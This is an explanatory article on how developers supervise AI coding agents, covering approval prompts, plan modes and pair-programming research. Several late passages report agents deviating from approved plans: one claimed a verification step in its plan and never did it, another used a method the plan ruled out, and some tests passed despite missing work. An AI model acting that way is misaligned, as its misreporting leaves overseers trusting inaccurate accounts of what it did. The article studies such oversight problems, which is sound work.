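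Developers may read all the generated code and still not understand it. One interviewee shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A developer that new to a language can notice clumsy or suspicious code, but can't easily tell whether the design suits the language or the rest of the program.

### Approving by habit

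Developers also have to answer approval prompts, for example before an agent runs a command, installs a package or reads a file containing passwords. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, which is not a clear difference. Some of these approvals are sensible, because nobody needs to study a familiar, harmless command every time.

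Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

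According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so the 97% could reflect good judgement. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

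Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval prompts with automatic screening. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so the 13.6% catch rate may be too low for developers on real projects. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Still, such a low rate suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them.

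Habituation is the weakening of a response through repetition. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at security warnings, in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second exposure. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people became less and less likely to heed the permission warnings shown when they installed phone apps. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

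Habituation can explain careless answers to approval prompts, which look alike and rarely matter. It less obviously explains how developers treat diffs, since each one is different. But some tools make accepting a diff equally automatic, and in *(Im)Paired Programming* the students who accepted edits just by sending their next prompt scored lowest on comprehension. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands. The diff may have given them something concrete to judge, or they may have been more careful people.

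### When developers step in

Developers don't leave agents entirely alone. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, most often for these reasons:

- The agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%).
- It had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).
- It had changed more than the developer asked for (51%).

Only about a third stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Most reported interventions therefore depended on developers knowing what they wanted and noticing that the agent was doing something else. A developer who has stopped following the work can still notice a broken button, but will probably miss an unnecessary new layer in the payment code.

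Sixty-five per cent of developers wanted the agent to pause before it touched critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when their instructions were unclear. Past problems seemed to shape these preferences. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted a pause for unclear instructions, compared with 40% of the rest. Among those who had stepped in over unrequested changes, 59% wanted a pause when the agent departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the rest.

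The developers interviewed in 2025 had rarely watched their agents work. They gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly, which made watching less useful. People may also overstate their vigilance in a survey. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied supervision in more detail in *The Work Behind Delegation*. They observed 19 experienced developers as each worked with an agent for about 40 minutes on a task of their own, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervised it.

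The researchers started from a framework by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. Park and colleagues rearranged these into seven stages:

- **Plan:** The developer sets goals and limits, and the written plan doubles as the agent's instructions.
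- **Monitor:** The developer watches the agent's reasoning, commands and edits.
- **Wait:** The developer leaves the agent running and does something else, such as supervising another agent or watching YouTube.
- **Review:** The developer checks the finished work.
- **Teach:** The developer sends the agent corrections and later reviews the work again.
- **Manual Fix:** The developer makes the correction by hand.
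- **Update Assets:** The developer records lessons in files that guide the agent on later tasks.

The last stage replaces Sheridan's learning stage, in which the supervisor's understanding improves. When a developer writes "keep the delay before payment retries" in an instruction file, the agent may do better next time, but a colleague who never reads the file learns nothing. A developer who works on another task while waiting for the agent starts the review with little idea of how the agent reached its result.

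Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, which probably made the diagrams resemble it more. The researchers then used their own version of the framework to analyse 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. They found that developers had to keep the agent's work in line with what they wanted, maintain code quality and keep up their own understanding of the code. The threads came from a search for detailed descriptions of supervision, so they probably overrepresent developers who take supervision seriously.

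Many of these developers had agents review one another's work, which can catch mistakes and poor code but does little for the developer's understanding. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function or database change without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Letting that understanding lapse has no immediate consequence, whereas a developer soon notices when the agent builds the wrong feature.

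### What happens to people who only monitor

Researchers recognised a similar problem in factories and cockpits long before coding agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch it and deal with whatever it can't handle.

Operators who control a plant by hand have a mental picture of its current state, built from the predictions and decisions they have been making. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over after only watching must act on much less information.

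Bainbridge also cited research showing that people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than people can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge concluded that where a person must check the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

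*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment in which people did a navigation task with a program that gave expert advice. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the program failed. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working things out themselves to passively receiving information. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they kept.

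People are more likely to monitor an automated system too little when it rarely fails, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019). In one experiment the paper describes, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. If this applies to coding agents, then as agents become more reliable, developers may miss a larger share of their mistakes.

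### How far the comparison holds for code

The half-hour limit on watching a display has little bearing on code review. Unlike the process an operator watches, which can change by the second, a diff stays the same, so the developer can read it slowly, run the tests again or open the same files next month.

Developers also skip code deliberately. Half the developers in the survey knew they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, whereas people who have grown used to a warning may not notice that they have stopped reading it. Changing a prompt's appearance might help with habituation, but it wouldn't give developers time to read thirty changed files.

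The older research applies more directly to approval prompts. As Wu and colleagues point out, the developer has to predict what an action will do, often in the middle of a task, and its effects may never appear in the code. The research also applies when a live service fails. If a shop starts charging customers twice, the developer on call has all the code available but needs to understand the payment system within minutes.

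Rereading has limits even without an emergency. Suppose the agent moved the retry into the background in March, and the developer first studies the change in June. The code will show how retries work now but perhaps not why, and as *Agentic process evidence* notes, there is no colleague to ask once the session ends. A new agent can only infer a reason from whatever text remains. A log of the original session might help, but only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

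By June, other changes may also depend on the March design, so the developer has more to read. None of these studies followed developers long enough to measure how often they go back to code they skipped. One interviewee in 2025 went back to make a change about as small as changing a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time understanding the code".

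## Pair programming as a model for the interface

Programmers have worked in pairs at one computer since the 1950s, but the software development method Extreme Programming made pairing widely known as one of its twelve core practices. One programmer, the driver, types while the other, the navigator, follows along and asks questions. Like developers using a coding agent, navigators have to understand code they aren't writing themselves. Because some pairs manage this well, several developers have argued that agents should work more like a human partner.

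### How two people keep up with each other

In *Two Elements of Pair Programming Skill*, Zieris and Prechelt (2021) analysed four sessions from a collection of more than 60 recorded at 13 companies. They concluded that good pairs build a shared mental model and maintain it throughout the session. When the partners' beliefs about the task or the software diverge, they notice and resolve the difference while still getting the work finished.

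For *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*, Bryant, Romero and du Boulay transcribed 24 hours of professional pairing at four companies, nearly 15,000 sentences. Textbooks had described the navigator as catching the driver's slips and thinking about the overall design while the driver dealt with details. The transcripts didn't support either role. Only about 2% of the sentences concerned spelling or syntax, and the driver spoke nearly half of those. Both partners talked at the same level of detail, most often about blocks of code (such as "the error handling") rather than single lines or the customer's business. The researchers suggest that this kind of talk may keep the navigator ready to take over.

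Chong and Hurlbutt, in *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming*, also found no consistent division of labour apart from the typing. They spent four months in 2005 observing teams at two startups in the San Francisco area. On one team, every workstation had two keyboards and two mice, and partners took over from each other whenever there was a pause. One pair swapped three times in two and a half minutes. Since either partner might type the next line, both have to follow the current one. When the team briefly tried sharing one keyboard, a programmer described the effect on his attention: "Okay! You do the work! I am drinking coffee right now!"

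Drivers also ask questions when they reach a choice. In one session, a programmer called Anthony was about to write code that follows links. He stopped typing and asked his partner, Ben, whether the code should check for links it had already visited, or whether that check should happen before it ran. Ben therefore knew about both designs before either was written, whereas the finished code would have shown him only one. In the online shop example, if the driver asked "Do we need this delay?" before deleting the two-second wait, a navigator who knew about the double charges could mention them.

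Plonka, Sharp and Van der Linden (2012), in *Disengagement in pair programming*, describe pairs in which one developer stops trying to understand the problem and lets the other work alone. Chong and Hurlbutt found that this happened when one partner knew much more than the other, and the less knowledgeable partner became passive to avoid holding up the work. Whoever was typing also tended to win small disagreements, because undoing a change took more effort than agreeing to it.

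Zieris and Prechelt describe a developer who scrolled through a file, ignored three of his partner's questions in two minutes, and then asked, "Shall we simply try to implement the methods?" The partner said yes, but could not judge the proposal. Many developers who approve an agent's changes are in the same position. The agent does all the typing, is often better at the programming language, and may have edited several files before the developer thinks of an objection.

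### Searls's complaint and his five features

After using the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in May 2025, the software developer Justin Searls wrote in the essay *Why agents are bad pair programmers* that agents "code faster than humans think". He compared them to the worst expert programmers he had paired with, who grabbed the keyboard and typed in silence until he gave up trying to follow. When they got stuck and asked him for help, he no longer knew what was going on. Sometimes they had been building the wrong thing.

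Searls suggested two remedies from his experience with people. One was to stop pairing, split the work into separate parts, let the agent build each part alone, and review the resulting pull requests (sets of changes submitted for approval). This avoids the frustration of trying to keep up, but it leaves the developer with the reviewing that many already find too much. The other was to keep pairing but deliberately slow down, by switching from the agent mode to one in which the assistant proposes individual edits and the developer accepts each by hand.

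He also asked toolmakers for five features:

- a setting for how many lines of code or words of prose the agent produces per minute
- a way to pause the agent, ask a question or object, and then carry on without derailing the work
- controls that reflect the task, such as a built-in to-do list or a link to the GitHub issue (the written request or bug report) that the session is meant to resolve
- agents with more self-doubt, which often stop to check why the developer wants something, ask for advice on the approach and raise concerns
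- voice conversation, so that the developer can keep looking at the code while talking.

All but the third of Searls's features have a clear counterpart in human pairs. The speed limit is the crudest. Human drivers type slowly enough for a partner to follow, but they also stop to think and explain. A developer could watch code appear at a comfortable pace without learning why the agent chose it. Voice might help more than it first appears to, because human partners keep each other informed by talking. Searls reported no tests of these features.

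### Fewer interruptions or more conversation

Earlier that month, Austin Henley of Carnegie Mellon University had made a related proposal in *Where are the proactive AI coding tools?* (Henley, 2025). He complained that commercial tools offered more and more suggestions in more and more places. He wanted a few valuable contributions instead, like those of a professional developer sitting next to him. Such a partner would ask clarifying questions, point out important details, discuss the trade-offs between designs and show progress along the way.

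Searls and Henley both wanted more discussion of the work, but Searls wanted agents to stop frequently and Henley wanted them to speak up only when it was worthwhile. Human pairs can go wrong by saying too much as well as too little. In one session that Zieris and Prechelt studied, two developers had just given a name to a number that appeared in several calculations. One then lectured the other for nearly two minutes about why this mattered, using hypothetical cases unrelated to their code. His partner, who had already understood, got more and more annoyed. Zieris and Prechelt call this "drowning the partner".

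Better pairs asked before explaining. A developer in his first week at a company asked whether his partner knew about a certain way of loading code. When his partner said no, he asked, "Should I tell you?" In another session, a developer who had written some of the code offered to open a function, and his partner said "not now". An agent could easily make offers like these, and a developer could refuse one in a second.

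But the developer who gave the lecture reasonably argued afterwards that some things need explaining unprompted, because the partner wouldn't know what to ask, or when. His partner agreed. Someone who has never heard of the double charges has no reason to accept an offer to explain a two-second wait. Optional explanations will therefore work best for gaps the developer already knows about. For gaps the developer doesn't know about, the agent has to judge when to give an explanation without waiting for the developer to accept one.

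### What tools have adopted

The clearest progress has been on discussion and pausing. Some of it had begun by the time Searls's essay appeared on Hacker News in June 2025. One commenter there typed "discuss first. Don't modify code yet" before each task. Another replied that Claude Code now had a plan mode that enforced this but was poorly documented. A third used a similar command in Aider to question and revise the agent's plan before telling it to start.

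Claude Code also lets users interrupt or correct a run, which comes close to the pause that Searls asked for. Plan mode covers less of what he wanted, because the discussion happens before the work starts, whereas Anthony's question to Ben came up in the middle of it. Anthropic has moved away from Searls's advice on pace, since Claude Code's default Auto mode rarely stops for approval.

Some developers found it harder to share the keyboard. One Hacker News commenter had hoped to alternate with the agent, each writing a little at a time, but found that editing the agent's code confused it. Another, using Claude 4 in the Zed editor, said that the agent always overwrote his changes if he edited the code before accepting it. Others had no such trouble, and one simply told the agent to reread the file. These are a few complaints about tools from mid-2025, and newer agents may handle edits better.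 But if taking over the keyboard keeps a navigator alert, a tool that makes small manual edits awkward discourages a useful habit.

Toolmakers may also have little commercial reason to slow their agents down. The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* said they understood their code less well with the agent but still preferred it to the restricted chatbot because it was quick and easy to use.

### Comparing human pairs with a developer and Copilot

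*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compares pairing with a person to pairing with an AI assistant. Researchers at Saarland University in Germany randomly assigned 19 computer science students to work either with another student or alone with GitHub Copilot, giving six human pairs and seven Copilot sessions. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager, a Python program of about 400 lines. Most of the functions read from or wrote to a database.

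The researchers recorded what the students said and asked those using Copilot to think aloud. They looked for episodes of knowledge transfer, which are attempts to close a gap in someone's knowledge. An episode starts when a person asks for knowledge or shares it. It might end when the person understands the answer ("I get it") or accepts it on trust ("If Copilot says so, it'll be right").

| | Human pairs | One student with Copilot |
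|---|---|---|
| Episodes per session | 35 | 18 |
| Ended in understanding | 62% | 58% |
| Ended in acceptance on trust | 12% | 28% |
| Abandoned after a distraction | 13% | 2% |
| Given up as too hard or frustrating | 10% | 11% |
| Dismissed as unnecessary | 3% | 1% |

The human pairs had almost twice as many episodes, but each pair contained two people who could learn something, so the numbers per person are about the same. A more informative difference is that students with Copilot accepted something on trust about five times per session, compared with about twice per person in the human pairs. But human partners were much more likely to wander off the subject and leave a question unanswered.

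Human pairs also talked about a wider range of topics. With Copilot, 84% of episodes were about the code itself, compared with 61% in human pairs, who spent more of their time on the programming language and on what the program was supposed to do. The program's purpose accounted for 10% of episodes in human pairs and 2% with Copilot. A developer who never discusses what a program is for will find it harder to learn why it works as it does.

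Most of the students had never used this database library and forgot the command that saves a change permanently. Copilot suggested it in one function, although they hadn't asked about it, and students realised they needed it in the others too.

Welter and colleagues didn't test anyone's understanding afterwards, so "I get it" counted as understanding even if it was false. A single researcher labelled the episodes, and four others checked a sample. The version of Copilot in the study offered only autocomplete, from OpenAI's Codex model. It had no chat, so students had no convenient way to ask it a question, and nothing matched the many short exchanges in the human pairs. A current agent would answer such questions at once, but developers might not ask them, since the students in *The Vibe Paradox* rarely asked their agent how the code worked.

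### Where the analogy breaks down

Pair programming is also an uncertain standard to copy. *Is AI the better programming partner?* (Ma, Wu and Koedinger, 2023) reviewed research on pairing with a human and with an AI, and found mixed results for each. Human pairs often produce better code or finish sooner, but each hour of pairing uses two hours of labour, and studies contradict one another. Some of the inconsistency may come from inexperience. Zieris and Prechelt point out that in one large experiment, 93 of the 98 pairs had never paired before.

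A more basic objection is that having the AI drive doesn't free the developer to navigate and think about the design, as the division of roles suggests it should. A human driver understands each statement as they write it and shares responsibility for the result. With an AI driver, as Ma and colleagues note, the developer alone is responsible for understanding the code at the level of individual statements, and often has to take over as driver. Human partners also agree on when to swap roles, whereas a developer with an assistant drifts between typing, directing and checking without anyone deciding who is responsible for what.

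The point about checking each statement was stronger when the usual tool was autocomplete, which suggested a few lines at a time and often got them wrong. Agents run the program and correct many of their own mistakes. The navigators in the study by Bryant and colleagues also rarely commented on syntax, so a good navigator may not need to check every statement. But they did need to know what each block of code was doing, and an agent that works silently doesn't tell the developer that.

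The lack of agreed roles matters more with agents. A human driver can see when the navigator has picked up a phone, and the blog post *Pair Programming* (2009) argues that bringing the navigator along is part of the driver's job. A coding agent carries on whether or not anybody is watching. The developer can stop following the work without deciding to, and may only find out how much they missed when something breaks.

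The time developers spend dealing with an assistant does not make up for the lack of conversation with a human partner. According to Ma and colleagues, human pairs spend about a third of their time mainly on communication, and Copilot users spend a similar share writing prompts and thinking about or checking suggestions. Checking a suggestion might make developers explain the code to themselves, which is one of the benefits of pairing, but there is no second person to notice when the explanation is wrong.

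### What people who pair with both report

Matt Wynne had been pairing for more than 20 years and using agents seriously for about six months when he wrote *Pair Programming in the Age of Agents*. He found agents good for thinking aloud, because their questions helped him notice things he had overlooked. They were worse at building on his ideas. He could prompt an agent to disagree with him, but the disagreement felt hollow. His agent also ended almost every response with a question. Wynne felt these questions drew him into continuing when a human partner would have suggested a break, even though they sound like what Searls had asked for in a conversational partner.

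One developer no longer took turns writing code with his agent and had created entire projects while barely reading the code. He called the arrangement "much more like delegation than collaboration". When two people make a decision together, by contrast, both can explain it to the rest of the team. Developers on a team also know where they have made compromises in a program, but an agent has this information only if someone writes it down.

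*Agents Aren't Juniors, They Are Amnesiac Spies* describes an agent that applied a named design pattern perfectly on the first try, which a junior developer would have needed much more help to do. But the agent never improved, however often the writer reworked its code. Instruction files can carry some lessons into the next session, but when a junior developer learns why a program works as it does, the team gains another person who understands it.

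In *Want to get better at coding agents?*, Marmorstein (2026) is more positive. He paired with colleagues for about three hours a week over ten years, and says the skills he learned, such as listening, giving context and tackling the difficult parts first, made him better at using agents. This is compatible with Wynne's experience, because a person can be good at briefing an agent and still not understand the program it writes.

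These views come from people who like pairing enough to write about it. Some developers who work in human pairs don't want an AI to join in. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites research by Ganeshan and Kobbenes, who found that developers used AI to work faster on their own but could find it an interruption when pairing with a person.

Whether pair programming with an AI helps developers understand the code may depend on how the AI takes part. Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, had 20 computer science students work alone with an AI assistant, in pairs with an assistant each, and in pairs sharing one. The assistant gave hints, answered questions and avoided revealing solutions too early. Students used less AI-generated code when they had a human partner, especially when they shared the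 assistant. They also said they felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them, because their partner could see what they were doing.

The responsibility is self-reported, and a student who uses less generated code doesn't necessarily understand more. Still, the finding fits the account of the interviewed developer who read every line because colleagues relied on his knowledge of the code. An agent can ask questions and pause as a human partner would, but a developer who ignores them doesn't let anybody down.

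## Showing the agent's intentions before it edits

In human pair programming, the driver often mentions a change before typing it, so the navigator has a chance to object. A coding agent can do the same in writing, by listing the files it intends to change and what it will do in each. A developer who spots a mistake in this plan only has to correct a sentence, whereas the same mistake may be in thirty files once the agent has finished.

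Most coding agents now have a plan mode that shows what they intend to do before they edit. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use it. One remembered that working without a plan had produced "a huge changeset that I cannot review". Similarly, developers in the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed coped with the demands of supervision partly by putting more of their effort into planning.

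### Plan mode step by step

Anthropic and Cursor's *Plan Mode* describe nearly the same sequence for their agents, and OpenAI's *Best practices* covers the first half of it for Codex:

1. The developer presses Shift+Tab to switch to plan mode and types the request.
2. The agent reads the relevant files. In Claude Code it may also run commands to explore the program.
3. The agent asks about unclear requirements. In Cursor this comes before the research.
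4. The agent writes the plan. Cursor's is a text file with file paths, references to code and a list of to-dos, as Smith explains in *Introducing Plan Mode*.
5. The developer asks for changes in the chat or edits the plan directly.
6. The developer approves the plan. Claude Code offers a choice between approving it and continuing in Auto mode, approving it but reviewing each edit by hand, and planning further.
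7. The agent carries out the plan.

Claude Code blocks source code edits until the developer approves, except in terminal sessions where the developer has enabled the option to bypass permission checks. Google's Gemini CLI limits the agent to some of its usual tools while it plans, according to *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026).

A developer who approves a plan in Claude Code and continues in Auto mode may not make another decision until the diff arrives. Developers can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches modes, accepts the plan when pressed at the approval prompt. To leave without approving, they have to press Escape first.

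If the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor advises the developer to undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, because this is often faster than fixing the code through further prompts. Revising the plan also keeps it accurate, whereas after ten follow-up corrections it no longer describes the program. Cursor saves plans in the developer's home directory by default, where colleagues won't see them unless the developer moves them into the project.

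Cursor recommends skipping the plan for small or familiar changes. Codex users have to decide whether to plan before they start a task, because the `/plan` command is unavailable while a task is running, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*.

### Specifications, to-do lists and shared plans

Specification-driven tools divide the plan into several documents. With Amazon's Kiro or GitHub's Spec Kit, the agent writes a specification, then a technical plan, then a task list, and the developer reviews each one before the agent writes the next. The developer can settle what the software should do before thinking about files. Kiro also has a command-line planner that asks several rounds of multiple-choice questions and then writes a single step-by-step plan.

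Garg (2026), in *Patterns for Reducing Friction in AI-Assisted Development*, proposes even more stages. Before the assistant writes any code, it and the developer agree on the program's capabilities, its components, how these interact, and the exact form of the data they exchange. Garg says nobody has validated the approach yet. More documents give a developer more chances to catch a misunderstanding, but also more to read, and many developers already skim a single plan.

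A live to-do list is much shorter. It stays on the screen while the agent works, and the agent ticks off items as it finishes them. Searls asked for this feature, which helps a developer who has been away see how much of the work is done. But a ticked item such as "add payment retries" doesn't show how the agent designed the retries, and the tick is only the agent's report that they work.

In some research systems, the person and the agent keep working on the plan as they carry it out. Cocoa, built to help people develop research ideas, lets them change steps, do some steps themselves, inspect intermediate results and replan. Magentic-UI also has the person and the agent write and run the plan together. Someone who does some of the steps will probably understand those steps better than someone who only approved them. But they have to stay with the task, which many people use an agent to avoid.

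### What a plan must contain

A useful plan lets the developer predict the code well enough to notice when the agent has written something else. Suppose the developer of the online shop asks for a way to reset forgotten passwords. An agent might propose either of these plans:

| | Vague plan | Checkable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Customers can reset their password by email. | The shop emails a link that works once and expires after 30 minutes. The page shows the same message whether or not the address has an account. |
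| Files | Update the login code. | Edit `login.html` and `accounts.py`. Add `password_reset.py` and a database table for the links. |
| Assumptions | None listed | The program that emails receipts can send the link (seen in `mail.py`). Each address belongs to one account (not checked; if false, a link could reset the wrong account). |
| Rejected alternatives | None listed | Emailing a temporary password, because anyone who later reads the email could use it. |
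| Left alone | None listed | Staff accounts, ordinary login and the checkout. |
| Checks | Add tests. | A test uses one link twice and expects the second attempt to fail. A person looks at the email on a phone. |

An agent could follow the vague plan and produce links that never expire. The checkable plan rules this out, and it also states assumptions that the developer can dispute. For example, the shop may have taken over a competitor and imported its customers, some of whom already had accounts under the same address. A developer who remembers this will see that the second assumption is false. The vague plan depends on the same assumption but doesn't state it, so nothing in the plan would remind the developer of the duplicate accounts.

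Existing tools use parts of this format. Salesforce's coding agent writes plans with a section for "non-goals". Felder and colleagues built a fuller version called Waypoint, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. Its plans list what the agent inspected and what it couldn't access. For each assumption, the agent has to identify evidence in the code, cite an outside source, point to a later check that will test it, or state that the assumption has no support. The plans also give reasons and rejected alternatives for decisions, and collapse details that only the agent needs.

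The developer can comment on any passage, edit it or reject an assumption. Waypoint accepts anything the developer doesn't reject, because asking developers to confirm every item might train them to click through the list. Before presenting the plan, the agent rereads it for unlisted assumptions. It can still miss one, especially if the relevant fact isn't in the code. One interviewee's agent had proposed a component that could never have worked, because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

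### Whether developers read plans

Six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One read at most a page and later lost 30 minutes during a deployment to something explained in a section they had skipped. Another said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

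Skimming a plan is sometimes reasonable. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Others accepted plans because they could easily undo the work. But another barely reviewed the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before", so that developer's understanding depended on the agent having followed the plan.

Approval rates are weak evidence of how carefully people read. Developers approved 82% of the plans produced by HULA, a system that requires approval before coding. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject approval prompts. Rejecting a plan means choosing to keep planning, so many of these rejections are probably requests for changes. This suggests that people engage more with plans than with approval prompts.

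Felder and colleagues then ran an experiment with 16 developers, students and researchers, most with five years of professional experience or less. Each planned two features for Karakeep, an unfamiliar bookmark manager: a way to restore deleted bookmarks and a way to reorder lists by hand. They planned one in Waypoint and the other in their agent's ordinary plan mode. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

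| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| ... about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| ... about required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| ... about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

With Waypoint, participants spent more than twice as long on the plan and raised more points about what the software should do. They mostly commented and left the rewriting to the agent, making 56 comments and two direct edits. But in seven of the 32 sessions, participants made no comments or requests.

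The extra time didn't measurably improve understanding. After each session, participants answered two questions about the codebase and one about the plan from memory, and did about equally well with either tool. Yet 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. A three-question quiz could easily miss an improvement, but there is also a risk that a well-organised plan may make people more willing to approve it without helping them understand it. Participants never saw the finished code, so the experiment didn't test whether a better plan would have helped them follow it.

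### Whether people notice a bad plan

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) write in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* that developers lose track of decisions buried in long prose plans and struggle to check code against them. They cite two earlier studies, but the one they cite for the difficulty of checking code didn't involve code.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how people recruited online worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking a flight and paying off a credit card. The analysis covered 248 participants after exclusions. Three of the agent's initial plans were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and the group.

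The credit card plan was flawed but still led to the right result more than 70% of the time, so trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The currency exchange plan never led to the right result, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent, which could perform only one action per step, left one out. The tutorial had covered this rule, but at most a fifth of these participants distrusted the plan.

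Letting people edit the plans didn't reliably help. It raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but lowered it from around 90% to around 80% on the alarm task, where the original plan was correct. Developers know much more about software than these participants knew about the simulated bank, so they may catch more errors, though they have less of an advantage in an unfamiliar codebase.

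The other study Kasibatla and colleagues cite, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024), was about data analysis. Splitting a task into editable steps and assumptions helped people steer the AI and check its work more than prompting it in a conversation did.

Kasibatla and colleagues' own experiment provides more direct evidence about programmers. Fourteen people, six of them professionals, each spent 25 minutes using Claude Code's planning workflow with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add a feature to a conference-management web application. Afterwards they described from memory which rules their code enforced, such as who could read a submitted paper. On average, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code. One participant realised during the questionnaire that the plan left out several cases: "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." These sessions were short, and none of the studies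 measured how well developers can compare a finished change with the plan they approved.

### Whether agents follow the plan

Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without further human help, then traced 51 requests that participants had added during review. The agents fulfilled 11 of the 18 requests made in ordinary plan mode and 31 of the 33 made in Waypoint. The numbers are small, and the two sets of requests differed. Waypoint also instructed the agent to record evidence for each check, which may have improved the results as much as the plan's format did. Waypoint runs took longer (21.7 minutes on average versus 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 versus $3.29).

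Six of the seven requests that agents neglected in ordinary plan mode concerned planned tests, final checks or delivery in small increments. The seventh came from a participant who wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The accepted plan called for a shared module that all 83 would use. The agent built the module, connected it to one place and edited the others individually, across 34 files. A developer who had read only the plan would have misunderstood how the program is structured.

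The researchers' tests of the requested behaviour didn't reveal such departures. Every run passed them, including 16 runs without any plan. One planned run passed even though it stopped after the server code and left out all the web and mobile changes, because the tests covered only the server side.

*From Plan to Action* examines adherence on a much larger scale. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent using GPT-5 mini, one of two DeepSeek models or Devstral-small tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 1 on the share of phases it included, the share it began in the right order, and how far it avoided unplanned kinds of work. The overall score was the cube root of the product of these three scores,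 so a low score on any one of them reduced it.

How closely the agents followed the plan depended on the model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, while Devstral-small generally did all four phases in order but added other work. Agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with none, but a poor plan was worse than no plan. When the plan was repeated every five steps, agents followed it more closely and got better results, which fits the researchers' suggestion that instructions lose influence as a run grows longer. On a harder set of bugs, adherence fell by 13% on average.

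These were generic instructions written by the tool's makers, and the models are weaker than the ones developers use in late 2026, so the study can't show how often a current agent departs from a plan its user has approved. Some departures are improvements. If the agent discovers halfway through the password reset that two accounts share an address, it should not carry on as planned. But the developer needs to hear about the change, because otherwise the approved plan becomes a misleading record of the program.

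### Reasons that don't match the work

A plan can also misrepresent whether or why the agent did something. One participant in the Waypoint experiment, using ordinary plan mode, asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original request. The agent added this comparison to the plan but never did it. With Waypoint, another agent decided how to sort a list using a method that the accepted plan had explicitly ruled out.

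In both cases, a developer could find the mismatch by checking the session log or the code. It is harder to tell whether a stated reason influenced the agent's choice. The agent might pick a design because it is common in the code it was trained on, then justify it on security grounds. Felder and colleagues traced the agents' actions but didn't test their stated reasons. They cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, while showing sources could help people judge how far to trust it.

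A developer can check whether an agent's stated reason is true without knowing whether it influenced the agent. If the plan keeps the checkout's two-second wait because the card company sometimes reports a failed payment by mistake and then corrects it, the developer can look for this in the company's documentation. A reason such as "to improve reliability" is too vague to check this way.

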